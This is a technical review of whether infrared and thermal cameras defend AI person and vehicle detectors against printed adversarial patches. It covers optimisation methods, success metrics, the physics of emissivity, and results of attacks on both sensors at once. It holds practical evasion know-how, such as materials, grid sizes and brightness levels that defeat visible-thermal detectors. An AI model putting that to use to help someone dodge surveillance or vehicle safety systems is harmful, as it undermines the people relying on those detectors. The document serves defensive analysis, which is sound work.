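# Infrared sensing as a defence against printed adversarial patterns

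## Printed attacks, infrared cameras and the proposed defence

A printed adversarial pattern is an image on paper, a sticker or clothing that makes a computer vision system miss or misread what is in front of the camera. Researchers have used such patterns to hide pedestrians from surveillance software and cars from aerial detection. The patterns work through colour and contrast, so an infrared camera, which may not pick up the ink at all, could be a defence. *Physical Countermeasures*, an entry in ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists patterns on stickers and T-shirts among the things an attacker might make or acquire. For attacks through the physical environment, PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes material from the catalogue, lists one mitigation, "Use Multi-Modal Sensors", which means using more than one kind of sensor.

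### From adversarial example to printed patch

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model get it wrong. In the classic form, a person looking at the image would not notice the alteration. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, define the problem as finding the smallest change δ to an image x such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where f is the model and δ must stay below a fixed size. With a patch, the attacker need not hide the change and can alter the pixels by any amount, but only inside one small area, which they can print and carry.

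Work on surveillance mostly concerns detectors, which are trained models that draw a box around each object in an image and give it a label, such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system keeps only the boxes that score above a threshold. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, put the usual threshold at around 0.5. An attacker can therefore hide somebody by lowering the score just below that threshold, for example from 0.9 to 0.45.

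Early adversarial examples often failed outside the computer, because a small change of viewpoint or light, or some camera noise, was enough to break them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the disturbances into the optimisation itself. Instead of tuning a pattern for one fixed image, they tuned it for the average over a large set of random changes. For a pattern that hides people, the goal becomes:

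minimise E[ s(x, t(p)) ] over all patterns p

Here x is a photograph of a person, t is a random change of angle, size, light or noise, s is the detector's confidence that a person is there, and E is the average over many photographs and many random changes. Athalye and colleagues demonstrated their method with a 3D-printed turtle. They picked "rifle" at random as the target label, and an image classifier gave the turtle that label in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints. It labelled the turtle correctly in two.

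*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) extended physical attacks on detectors from stop signs to people. Stop signs all look alike, but people differ in clothes, build and pose, so the researchers used photographs of many different pedestrians. Their program pasted the current pattern onto each person, randomly varying its rotation, size, brightness and contrast and adding some noise. It then ran YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time, and calculated how to change each pixel of the pattern to lower the detector's score. Over many rounds, this turned random speckle into a pattern that suppressed the detector's response, without changing the detector itself. Two penalties kept the pattern printable, one on colours that a common printer cannot reproduce and one on abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels.

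The finished patch was a square about 40 centimetres wide that a person could hold in front of the body. At a threshold of 0.4, YOLOv2 kept 26.46% of its original detections when the best patch covered part of each person, compared with 87.14% when the patch was random noise. The best patch was designed to lower the detector's score for whether any object was present. A patch designed to lower only the score for "person" left 77.58% of the original detections.

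All of these numbers come from patterns pasted into stored photographs. Thys and colleagues also printed the patch and filmed people holding it, but they gave no figures for that test, saying only that the patch worked quite well as long as it was held in the right position.

### Measuring success

The usual measure is the attack success rate. For a hiding attack, this is the share of targets that the detector misses. For an attack that creates false objects, it is the share of those objects that the detector reports. Studies define a miss differently. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counts an image as a success for the attacker if no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 overlaps the real person's box by more than 0.5. Overlap is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover together.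 A stricter overlap rule makes the same attack look stronger, because a slightly misplaced box then counts as a miss.

An attack's success rate, reported alone, also hides how often the detector fails without an attack. Suppose a person walks past a camera three times, and each walk gives 200 frames.

| What the person carries | Frames missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 10% |
| A blank card | 30 | 15% |
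| The adversarial card | 120 | 60% |

The pattern itself accounts for 45 percentage points of the 60% attack success rate that many papers would report. The detector misses one frame in ten anyway, and a card of that size adds another five points to the miss rate by covering part of the body.

Subtracting the no-attack miss rate matters most after dark, when infrared cameras are often used. In simulated street scenes with no attack, *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) recorded miss rates of 5.56% in sunshine and 30.56% on a clear night. One of its patterns raised these rates to 41.67% and 79.17%. The raw rates make the attack look almost twice as successful at night, but it added 36 percentage points by day and 49 at night.

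Average precision is the other common measure. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off across all thresholds as a number from 0 to 100%. A successful hiding attack lowers it.

The studies also set their starting scores differently. Yan and colleagues, like Thys and colleagues, treat whatever the detector finds in the clean images as the truth, which makes its score without an attack 100% by definition. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, also start from 100%, because they keep only test images in which the detector already finds the pedestrian with high confidence. Both methods exclude pedestrians that the detector misses without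 an attack. In the sunny scenes of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, average precision fell from 71.44% before the attack to 47.97% after it, a drop that is not directly comparable with a fall from a built-in 100%.

### What the attacker knows, and where the pattern works

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target model's internals, including its parameters, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the score. A black-box attacker lacks this access, but can query the model and observe its output, or design a pattern for another model and hope it also works on the target. Researchers use the term "transfer" when a pattern works on a model it wasn't designed for, or when a pattern designed for one kind of camera works on another.

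Patterns made to fool one detector do not reliably fool others. Thys and colleagues wrote that their patterns did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, which has a quite different design. Seven years later, Huang and colleagues put the original 2019 pattern on computer-rendered pedestrians. YOLOv2, the detector it was made for, missed 52.57% of the targets, compared with 13 to 17% for plain white, grey or noise patterns. Small versions of three newer detectors, YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12, still found between 92 and 97% of the targets.

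Newer detectors are still vulnerable to adversarial patterns. Yan and colleagues also ran the 2019 method, apparently optimising a new pattern for each detector, and average precision in their digital tests fell to about 16% on both YOLOv8 and YOLOv9. An old printout loses its effectiveness when the model changes, but an attacker with access to the new model can make another one.

An adversarial pattern can be less effective when printed and filmed on a real object in a physical trial than when pasted into stored images in a digital test. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference with two off-the-shelf attacks on five objects, including a car, a stop sign and a cup. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a pattern, 0.66 with a pasted one and 0.90 with the same pattern in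 print. Printing altered more than 99% of the pixels, even on an industrial machine. Camera noise and small changes in the surroundings also altered pixels. In photographs of an unchanged laboratory scene taken 30 seconds apart, about 78% of the pixels differed.

Digital tests can even rank patch designs wrongly. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that strips around a car worked best digitally, while a printed sheet on the roof worked best in real aerial images. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, also report that pasted-pattern tests can predict high success in close, slanting views where the physical patch almost never works.

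Still, some printed attacks work very well on real camera footage. Zhang and colleagues covered a shirt and a pair of trousers with one optimised texture and filmed two people turning in circles. Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 96.06% of the images. The team then tested nine software defences one at a time, including filters that mask suspicious regions and retraining on adversarial examples, and the attack still succeeded more than 64% of the time against each one. This was a demanding test because they had optimised the texture against a group of defended models, but the results give defenders a reason to look beyond software.

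### Two kinds of infrared, two ways of using it

The term "infrared camera" can refer to two different kinds of camera. The first records near-infrared, which is light just beyond visible red. Ordinary silicon camera sensors pick up reflected near-infrared unless a filter blocks it, and many security cameras move that filter aside at night and light the scene with infrared lamps. The second kind, a thermal camera, records long-wave infrared, at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres. Objects themselves emit most of this radiation, so a person's warm body shows up even in total darkness.

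Near-infrared and thermal cameras record a printed pattern differently. In near-infrared, the pattern's visibility depends on how the inks and dyes reflect light that the eye cannot see. In a thermal image, it depends on temperature and on emissivity, which is how much thermal radiation a surface emits compared with an ideal emitter at the same temperature. A pattern could fade in one and persist in the other, so a result from a near-infrared night-vision security camera does not carry over to a thermal camera, or the reverse. Many authors, including Wei and colleagues, write "infrared" when they mean thermal.

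A defender also has to decide whether to replace the visible-light camera with an infrared one or use both. Replacing it removes the image the printed pattern was designed to attack, but the system also loses colour and most printed information, such as the text on a road sign, and the attacker still has only one sensor to fool. Using both keeps the visible image and adds a second one that the pattern may not affect. How much this helps depends on how the system combines the two images, because a model that has learned to rely on the visible one may still fail to detect the person.

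### Three claims inside one defence

The argument for infrared sensing bundles together three claims, and each can hold or fail without the others.

Wei and colleagues claim that a printed pattern disappears in thermal infrared, because thermal cameras record heat radiation and the pattern exists only in visible appearance. This is plausible, but they report no measurements to support it. To test it directly, researchers would film the same printed object with a visible-light camera and a thermal camera at the same time, check whether the differently coloured areas can be distinguished in the thermal image, and compare the detectors' miss rates. They would also need a blank sheet as a control, because a card in front of the chest blocks some body heat whatever is printed on it, so a thermal detector could miss the person for reasons unrelated to the pattern. Near-infrared cameras need separate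 measurements for each ink.

Another claim for the defence is that an attacker must spend more to fool an infrared camera. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, observe that anyone can print a visible pattern or show it on an LED display, whereas infrared patterns are hard to "print". Attackers have instead used materials that change how much heat reaches the camera, such as the aerogel insulation in Wei and colleagues' patches. But these attacks can quickly become easier to make. Wei and colleagues report that their patches take about half an hour to produce, compared with roughly ten hours for the previous year's clothing.

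That comparison is between two thermal attacks, so it doesn't show how either compares with a printed one. A fair test of the cost claim would compare what it takes to hide a person with printed patterns (which some companies already sell on clothing) and with thermal materials, at the same success rate and over the same angles and distances. It would count the skill, test equipment and access to the target model as well as the materials.

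For a buyer, the most important claim is that the whole system becomes less exposed to attack. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that results from visible-light images alone can overstate or understate the practical risk, and that robustness is a property of the complete system over time and across its sensors. The relevant evidence is therefore a trial that compares the complete system with and without the infrared camera, using the same people, places and thresholds, against attackers who know the camera is there. Records of attacks on systems in use would also be relevant.

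That trial should also measure performance without an attack. In the invented example above, the visible camera missed 10% of frames normally and 60% under attack. Suppose a thermal camera is unaffected by the print but always misses 25% of frames. Replacing the visible camera with it would cut misses under attack by more than half, but raise them by 15 percentage points for everyone else. If every miss matters equally, the replacement is worthwhile only when more than 30% of the people passing the camera carry a pattern. A bank worried about one determined intruder would weigh the misses differently from a carmaker worried about every pedestrian.

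## Theory: what a printed pattern looks like to a thermal camera

Experience with calibrating thermal cameras supports Wei and colleagues' claim that print disappears in a thermal image. To measure the distortion of a camera's lens, engineers photograph a chessboard pattern from several angles. A sheet from an office printer works for a visible-light camera but usually not for a thermal one. In *Infrared Camera Geometric Calibration*, ElSheikh, Abu-Nabah and colleagues (2023) note that the squares of a paper chessboard are invisible to infrared cameras at normal temperatures. They list workarounds that researchers have tried, including floodlights, hair dryers, aluminium tape and a block of ice. These workarounds show which conditions make a pattern visible again.

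### Emission and reflection

An opaque surface emits radiation of its own and reflects some of the radiation that reaches it from its surroundings. The total power leaving each square metre is:

εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT_s⁴

The emitted part is εσT⁴, where T is the surface's real temperature in kelvin (K) and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The emissivity ε, which runs from 0 to 1, is the fraction of an ideal emitter's output, σT⁴, that the surface emits.

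The reflected part is (1 − ε)σT_s⁴, where T_s is the temperature of the surroundings, such as walls, ground or sky. Under Kirchhoff's law of thermal radiation, which *The Electron in the Maze* (2018) applies to thermal cameras, a surface absorbs a fraction of incoming radiation equal to its emissivity, ε. An opaque surface reflects the rest, so its reflectance is 1 − ε. Polished metal reflects well and therefore emits poorly.

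A thermal camera cannot separate the two parts. It measures the radiation that arrives and calculates how hot an ideal emitter would have to be to produce it. The result is the apparent temperature, which can differ from the real one. *Use Low-Cost Materials to Increase Target Emissivity*, a guide from the thermal camera maker FLIR, shows a thermal image of a mug whose leaf decoration looks colder than the rest of the surface, although both are at the same temperature.

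The formula simplifies a few things. It covers the whole spectrum, whereas a camera that records 8 to 14 micrometres receives a little over a third of what a surface at 305 K emits. Precise work requires the emissivity in the camera's own band, which is why *A visible-infrared compatible camouflage photonic crystal* (2021) adds up emission and reflection over that band only. The formula also uses a single temperature for the surroundings, leaves out absorption by the air, and does not apply to materials such as thin polyethylene, which lets much of the long-wave radiation through. These simplifications make little difference to the comparison between ink and metal.

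### Fabric, film and ink at the same temperature

Suppose a shirt has a surface temperature of 305 K (about 32 °C) in a room at 293 K (about 20 °C). Its fabric has an emissivity of 0.95, within the range of 0.92 to 0.96 that the review *Smart Textiles for Visible and IR Camouflage Application* gives for textiles. Part of the shirt carries a metallic film with an emissivity of 0.06, the value for a commercial window film that Kim, Yu and Ro (2023) laid over a printed pattern in *Multispectral Invisible Coating*. The film lets about 70% of visible light through, so the print underneath stays visible to an ordinary camera.

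The shirt also has two printed areas, whose emissivities come from a table in a FLIR manual, ManualsLib's *Emissivity tables* (2010). The table gives 0.92 to 0.94 for paper in four colours at 8 to 14 micrometres.

| Surface at 305 K | Emissivity | Emitted (W/m²) | Reflected (W/m²) | Total (W/m²) | Apparent temperature (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 0.95 | 466 | 21 | 487 | 304.4 |
| Print, highest value | 0.94 | 461 | 25 | 486 | 304.3 |
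| Print, lowest value | 0.92 | 451 | 33 | 485 | 304.1 |
| Metallic film | 0.06 | 29 | 393 | 422 | 293.8 |

The film looks about 11 K colder than the fabric beside it, though both are equally warm. Nearly all the radiation leaving the film is reflected from the room, so the camera assigns it roughly the temperature of the room. The surroundings therefore limit how cold such a material can look. *Graphene-enabled adaptive infrared textiles* (2020) describes cloth with an adjustable emissivity and reports that the laboratory's 21 °C background limited the lowest apparent temperature the cloth could reach. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) leaves out reflected radiation when simulating a visible-and-thermal attack. Leaving it out here would give the film an apparent temperature of about −122 °C.

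The two printed areas differ by only about 0.2 K. Whether a camera can detect this difference depends on its sensitivity, the smallest temperature difference it can distinguish from its own noise. The research camera in *Smart patterned surfaces with programmable thermal emissivity* (2017) has a sensitivity of 0.045 K or better. The handheld camera in *A Novel Image Inpainting Approach for Geometric Calibration* (Sahal, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026), bought for about £400, has a rated sensitivity of 0.07 K. *The Conception of Test Fields for Fast Geometric Calibration* (Fryskowska-Skibniewska, Delis and colleagues, 2022) gives a sensitivity of 0.1 to 0.2 K for simple commercial cameras.

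So "invisible" is slightly too strong. In this example, a good thermal camera could barely detect the difference between the printed areas, and a simple one would probably lose it in noise. But the person differs from the room by more than 11 K, about fifty times the variation the print adds. A visible-light detector would receive the same pattern at full contrast.

### When the contrast vanishes

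For two materials at the same real temperature, subtracting one radiation balance from the other leaves:

contrast = Δε · σ(T⁴ − T_s⁴)

where Δε is the difference in their emissivities. When the surface is not much warmer or colder than its surroundings, the difference in apparent temperature is roughly Δε(T − T_s). For the film and fabric that is 0.89 × 12, or 10.7 K.

If the surface and its surroundings are at the same temperature, the contrast is zero whatever the materials, because a low-emissivity surface emits less but reflects exactly enough to make up the difference. ElSheikh and colleagues point out that a calibration board becomes indistinguishable in this case. If the surroundings are warmer than the surface, the contrast changes sign. With the shirt at 305 K and the walls at 313 K, for example, the film would look about 7 K hotter than the fabric.

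Engineers therefore warm their boards. ElSheikh and colleagues left a steel plate with a pattern printed in ultraviolet-cured ink in direct sunlight until it reached about 45 to 50 °C, then photographed it in a room at 22 °C. The ink had an emissivity of 0.931 and the bare steel 0.239. Even with this large difference in emissivity, the images degraded as the plate cooled, so the team took it back into the sun after every six pictures, or about every five minutes.

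Warming can also make ordinary black-on-white print visible to a thermal camera. Sahal and colleagues had a chessboard printed in black ultraviolet-cured ink on a glossy white panel and warmed it with a fan heater. They used a cheap thermal camera and switched off its option to blend in visible light. After they removed the cursor that the camera stamps on every image, their software found the chessboard in all 75 thermal images of the white panel. They could not tell how much of the contrast came from emissivity and how much from uneven heating.

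For a pedestrian, the relevant temperature is that of the clothing's outer surface. A thin shirt may be 10 K warmer than a cool room. The outside of a thick winter coat is much closer to the air temperature, so print on it should show even less than print on a shirt.

### How much inks really differ

The assumed gap of 0.02 comes from coloured paper at 70 °C, so it is a stand-in for print on clothing. Most other measurements also show small differences, but the evidence is patchier than the confident statements in the literature suggest.

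Fryskowska-Skibniewska and colleagues tested this most directly. They fixed samples of about 40 materials to a board, including metals, cork and fabric, along with six kinds of paper, and filmed it with a thermal camera made for drones. Paper and printed ink differed too little to give adequate contrast. For their calibration boards they chose cotton, with an emissivity of about 0.97, and aluminium foil, at 0.04. *Sparse Depth Enhanced Direct Thermal-infrared SLAM Beyond the Visible Spectrum* (2019) likewise reports that boards printed on ordinary paper give off near-uniform radiation. *Point Cloud Hand–Object Segmentation Using Multimodal Imaging with Thermal and Color Data* reports that black and white printed squares emit almost equally in the long-wave band, though the same board works well for near-infrared cameras. These two papers mention the effect as a known nuisance and give no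 measurements.

A study summarised by the US National Institute of Justice measured four fabrics with and without dried blood, a stain obvious to the eye. Between about 8 and 12 micrometres, the blood raised the emissivity of nylon and cotton by 0.01, polyester by 0.03 and acrylic by 0.05. On the 305 K shirt, those increases would change the apparent temperature by 0.1 to 0.6 K.

Only the long-wave entries in FLIR's table match the band that a thermal camera records, and they also fit what the calibration engineers found. The total-spectrum entries, which come from a different source, list yellow paper at 0.72, red at 0.76 and dull black at 0.94. The gap of 0.22 between yellow and black would produce a contrast of 2.6 K on the shirt, which any thermal camera would show. In another manual, FLIR tells users to treat its emissivity values as recommendations only.

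Measuring the difference in emissivity between two inks is hard. Sahal and colleagues compared their black ink with a strip of electrical tape of known emissivity at three temperatures, and got values of 0.89, 0.88 and 0.82. That spread is more than three times the gap that would separate one colour from another. Filming a multicoloured print directly, with all its colours at one temperature, would be a better test than looking up each ink's emissivity in a table.

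The ink's chemistry matters more than its colour. Pimenta, Pereira and Fangueiro (2021), in *Textile Pattern Design in Thermal Vision*, printed a polyester knit with a pigment containing copper powder, which lowered its emissivity from 0.76 to 0.50. On the example shirt, that would be a contrast of about 3 K. They concluded that a material's visible colour did not determine how well it worked in camouflage clothing. The layer of air between cloth and skin had a large effect, because it changes how much body heat reaches the outside.

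A surface's visible and thermal appearance can also be set almost independently. *Visibly Transparent and Infrared Reflective Coatings for Personal Thermal Management* (Woo, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a coating that lets through more than 80% of green light but has an emissivity below 0.2 between 7 and 14 micrometres. Laid over a poster, it would leave the picture readable and turn the same area into a thermal mirror. An attacker can do little to the thermal image with ordinary ink, but metallic pigment in the printer or a sheet of transparent film removes much of that difficulty.

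### Under a clear sky

Outdoors, T_s is often far below the air temperature. The atmosphere is fairly transparent between 8 and 14 micrometres, so a surface facing a clear sky receives little radiation from above in this band, much less than it would under clouds.

Suppose the shirt fabric, film and print, still at 305 K, are now on the roof of a car under a sky with an apparent temperature of 253 K (−20 °C). The film then looks about 46 K colder than the fabric, compared with 11 K indoors. The gap between the two printed areas grows from 0.2 to 0.8 K, which even a simple camera should register.

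*PST900* (2019) describes an earlier calibration board that used this effect. The board was highly polished aluminium with matte black squares on it. Its designers placed it so that the metal reflected the cold sky, which gave strong contrast without a heater.

The direction a surface faces therefore matters. A car roof seen from a drone reflects mostly sky. A shirt on a standing person reflects a mixture of sky, pavement and buildings, so its contrast is lower and changes as the person moves. Fryskowska-Skibniewska and colleagues found more interference in images of a vertical board than of one lying flat, because the upright board picked up radiation from nearby objects. So an aerial detector on a clear night and a security camera in a lobby could give quite different results for the same printed sheet.

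### Sunlight on dark and pale print

The analysis so far assumes that the differently coloured areas have the same real temperature, but sunlight can heat them to different temperatures. Black and white inks may emit almost equally at 10 micrometres and still absorb very different shares of sunlight, nearly all of which arrives at wavelengths below 3 micrometres. This is consistent with Kirchhoff's law, which holds separately at each wavelength.

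A rough estimate of the temperature difference between dark and pale areas is:

ΔT ≈ Δα · G / h

where Δα is the difference in the share of sunlight they absorb, G is the strength of the sunlight, and h is the rate at which the surface sheds heat to the air and its surroundings. With Δα = 0.5, bright sun at 800 W/m² and a typical h of 20 W/m²K in light wind, the dark area ends up 20 K warmer. Stronger wind might halve that. Even so, the difference is many times the 0.2 K that emissivity alone produced indoors.

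Engineers have used this effect to make ordinary printed patterns visible to thermal cameras. *Real-time Human Detection in Fire Scenarios using Infrared and Thermal Imaging Fusion* (2023) describes leaving a chessboard in the sun until its black and white squares appear in the thermal image. *PST900* explains that a flood lamp heats black ink more than white, so the chessboard appears inverted, with the black squares bright. *Long Range 3D with Quadocular Thermal (LWIR) Camera* (2019) describes lighting a pattern with ten 500-watt floodlights. The team also had to print the white areas, because the bare white board reflected the lamps almost like a mirror in the long-wave band. Gloss can therefore create thermal contrast too, and an attacker might overlook it.

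In sunlight, a printed adversarial pattern looks something like a photographic negative to a thermal camera. Dark areas appear bright, and two colours that absorb the same amount of sunlight merge. Visible colour only partly predicts which colours will merge, because about half of the sun's energy arrives as near-infrared light, and two inks that look equally dark can absorb different amounts of it. A pattern designed for a visible-light detector has no particular reason to work in this altered form, but an attacker who knows how each colour heats up can plan for it, as the CDUPatch attack tries to do.

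The effect also depends on the weather and the time of day. Thermal contrast on printed boards fades as they approach the temperature of their surroundings. *On RGB-TIR Stereo Calibration under Extreme Resolution Asymmetry* (2026) describes this as a recurring limitation and reports that one team slowed the fading by placing a heated paper chessboard on a ceramic tile. Clothing stores far less heat than a tile, so a light shirt of about 150 grams per square metre would lose most of its sun-made pattern within half a minute of its wearer stepping into the shade. A thick painted panel could hold its pattern for much longer. At night, when operators rely most on thermal cameras, there is no sunlight to renew the pattern.

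### Why fine patterns blur

Visible adversarial patterns often contain small patches of strongly contrasting colour. A thermal version of the same pattern would lose much of this detail, partly because heat spreads sideways from warm areas into cold ones. In a thin sheet, it spreads over a distance of roughly:

L = √(kd / h)

where k is the material's thermal conductivity, d is its thickness and h is again the rate of heat loss. With typical values, L is about 1 millimetre for cotton cloth and 4 to 5 centimetres for the steel panel of a car. Heated shapes much smaller than L fade into their neighbours. A sunlit pattern on a T-shirt could therefore stay quite sharp, while a sticker in close contact with a car door would show only broad warm and cool areas. This blurring affects differences in real temperature. A piece of metallic film keeps its sharp edge because its contrast comes from emissivity.

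The sensor's resolution sets a second limit. Fryskowska-Skibniewska and colleagues used a camera with 640 × 512 pixels and a field of view 32 degrees wide. Each pixel covers 1.7 millimetres at a distance of 2 metres and almost 9 millimetres at 10 metres. They note that an object must span three pixels for the camera to measure its temperature correctly, because radiation from neighbouring areas spills over. By that rule, the camera could resolve about 15 areas across the 40-centimetre patch of Thys and colleagues at 10 metres, and five at 30 metres. The cheaper camera of Sahal and colleagues, with 320 × 240 pixels and a wider view, could resolve about four at 10 metres. A full-HD visible camera has three times as many pixels across the image as the better of these two.

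A thermal camera also records no colour, only one intensity per pixel, as *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains. A visible-light camera records red, green and blue, and an attacker can tune all three. The car cameras described in the paper produce 14-bit or 16-bit images, which software typically reduces to 8 bits, or 256 shades of grey, before a detector uses them. If those shades evenly cover a 40 K temperature range in a scene, each step is about 0.16 K. The film on the shirt would then differ from the fabric by nearly 70 shades, and the two printed areas from each other by one or two. Many cameras don't spread the shades evenly, however, and automatic contrast adjustment can strengthen a faint pattern or erase it.

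These limits most affect a pattern copied unchanged from an attack on visible-light cameras. An attacker designing for a thermal camera would use large, simple shapes, which remain distinct despite the spread of heat and a coarse sensor.

### What the defender gives up

A thermal camera barely registers printed ink, whether the ink carries an attack or useful information. It shows a road sign mainly as a plate at a certain temperature. The number on a speed limit sign, the difference between a white and a yellow lane marking, and most text on vehicles and shopfronts depend on visible colour. Some of these details may appear in sunshine, or where metal foil meets paint, but a car can't rely on sunshine to read signs. A surveillance operator searching for a person in a red jacket would also lose the jacket's colour.

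This is a strong argument for keeping the visible-light camera wherever the system has to read something. The loss matters less for a detector that only has to find warm bodies.

Glass is also a problem because ordinary glass is opaque to long-wave infrared. This is why, as Bhupathiraju and colleagues note, thermal cameras need lenses made of materials such as germanium or zinc selenide. It also means that a thermal camera, unlike a visible-light one, can't record the road from behind a car's windscreen. Teaching material from Cal Poly Humboldt gives glass an emissivity of 0.92, so a window shows up mostly at its own temperature, with a weak reflection of whatever is in front of it. A person behind a shop window or the side of a glass bus shelter is therefore visible to an ordinary camera but hidden from a thermal one, even without an adversarial pattern.

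## Comparison tests: visible-light patterns on thermal and two-sensor detectors

In theory, ordinary print should almost vanish from a thermal image unless sunlight has warmed it. A search of recent preprints found no trial in which researchers used a thermal camera to film someone in an adversarial printed shirt and counted how often a thermal detector missed the wearer, though one may exist. Most researchers have instead pasted patterns into stored pairs of visible and thermal images. One group has also filmed printed boards on car roofs with both kinds of camera.

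### Claims and tests

Papers about attacks on thermal cameras often dismiss printed patterns in a single sentence. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes visible-light methods as ineffective against thermal sensors because they change only the colours that a surface reflects. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* that patterns designed for visible light do not show up effectively in thermal images. These background statements, like the similar claim by Wei and colleagues, are based on physics rather than a test. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) instead says that hot and cold materials cannot reproduce the colours and fine textures of visible attacks. That limits what an attacker can build for a thermal camera, but it doesn't show whether ordinary print has any effect on one.

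Some experiments cover both sensors but test each pattern only on the sensor it was designed for. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared their heated T-shirt design with eleven earlier attacks. They ran the six visible patterns only on visible images and the five infrared ones only on infrared images. The pattern of Thys and colleagues, for example, hid 34.6% of the people in one visible dataset from the detector YOLOv3, but the comparison has no infrared result for it.

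In a digital test, researchers also have to decide what a printed pattern looks like in the thermal image, and that decision can determine the result in advance. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested a new attack and a range of older ones on visible-infrared detectors. They used a small model, which predicts an infrared brightness for each colour, to give the older visible-light patterns an infrared version too. With this infrared version, the method of Thys and colleagues hid 51.9% of the vehicles from the COMO detector in a set of aerial images. This result applies only to print that stays visible in infrared, so it can't show what happens when print disappears.

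In a test of the new attack's separate components, a basic version hid 53.1% of the vehicles from COMO with the colour-to-infrared model and 32.3% without it. The lower figure appears to be the result for a pattern in the visible image alone. If so, a clean infrared image helped the detector considerably, but it still missed almost a third of the vehicles.

Unlike the prints themselves, the method for designing printed attacks carries over easily to thermal images. *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021) describes applying the optimisation of Thys and colleagues to greyscale thermal images, with little change beyond removing colour. The difficulty was displaying a thermal pattern on a real object. The researchers considered diodes and resistors and settled on small light bulbs.

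### Attacking one image or both

Kim and colleagues, whose window film appeared in the shirt example, ran the clearest comparison. They attacked the visible image alone, the thermal image alone, and both together, using the same detector and patch size each time.

The target was a leading pedestrian detector from 2021 built on Faster R-CNN. It runs separate networks on the visible-light and thermal images, picks out regions that may contain a person, joins the two networks' internal features and bases its decision on them. Researchers call this mid fusion. Early fusion combines the two images as pixels, and late fusion combines finished detections.

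The team tested the attacks on two sets of images. The first was their own collection of 3,000 visible-thermal pairs from 293 surveillance scenes, such as building entrances, hallways and pavements, with half the pairs taken by day and half at night. Most of the pedestrians were more than 100 pixels tall. The second was a public set of driving scenes from FLIR. They fine-tuned the detector on part of each collection and held back 1,151 surveillance pairs and 1,059 driving pairs for testing. (The passage on the attacks gives the sizes of the training sets instead, but its scores without an attack match those for the held-back pairs.)

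The patch was 25% as tall and 15% as wide as the person's height, or about 44 by 26 centimetres for someone 1.75 metres tall. The table gives the detector's average precision.

| Images attacked | Surveillance scenes | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 76.3% |
| Visible only | 83.2% | 68.9% |
| Thermal only | 80.9% | 64.7% |
| Both | 12.1% | 19.5% |

Attacking one image lowered the detector's performance by 7 to 14 percentage points. Attacking both lowered it by 82.3 points in the surveillance scenes and 56.8 in the driving scenes, about three times the sum of the two separate drops. One would expect this if each image can largely make up for the other when only one is attacked.

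The visible-only result matters most for the proposed defence, and it is encouraging. Kim and colleagues optimised the visible-only pattern against the complete detector, with access to its internals, so it represents a skilled attacker who knows about the thermal camera but can use only ink. An older pattern, made for a different detector with no thermal input, would probably do worse.

But the experiment can't show how much of this resistance came from the thermal camera, because Kim and colleagues did not test an attack of the same size on a comparable detector that used only the visible image. They also left the thermal image unchanged in the visible-only attack, which assumes that the print doesn't appear in the thermal image and that the card blocks no body heat.

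Average precision can also understate how many people a detector misses, because it depends on whether real people score higher than false detections, not on whether they clear a particular threshold. If a pattern pushes a person's score just below the threshold, the system misses them, but average precision barely changes if the false detections score lower still. Zhu, Ming and colleagues report one attack that hid 53.7% of vehicles from COMO but lowered average precision by only 20.9 points. The 11-point drop in the surveillance scenes could therefore mean more missed people than it suggests, depending on the threshold the operator uses.

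### How much thermal detail an attack needs

A visible pattern can use millions of colours. Kim and colleagues attacked both the visible and thermal images of the surveillance scenes to test how many levels of thermal brightness the attack needed.

| Levels of thermal brightness | Drop in average precision (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59.2 |
| 3 | 82.3 |
| 5 | 86.1 |
| 10 | 87.0 |

Two levels produced most of the attack's effect, and going from three to ten added less than five points. An attacker therefore doesn't need a thermal printer with fine control over every point. Three levels are easy to make. The team used bare fabric, the window film from the shirt example and a second film with an emissivity of 0.4. On that shirt, the second film would have an apparent temperature of about 298 K, between those of the other two surfaces.

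The layout was more detailed than the shading. The best version divided the patch into a grid of 20 by 12 cells, each about 2.2 centimetres wide on a person 1.75 metres tall. A coarser grid of 15 by 9 cells reduced the drop to 69.0 points, and finer grids reduced it to 79.2 points (25 by 15) and 76.7 points (30 by 18). The camera also limits the useful detail. Kim and colleagues' camera has 640 pixels across a 32-degree view, so by the three-pixel rule in the previous section, 2.2-centimetre cells start to blur into each other beyond about 8 metres.

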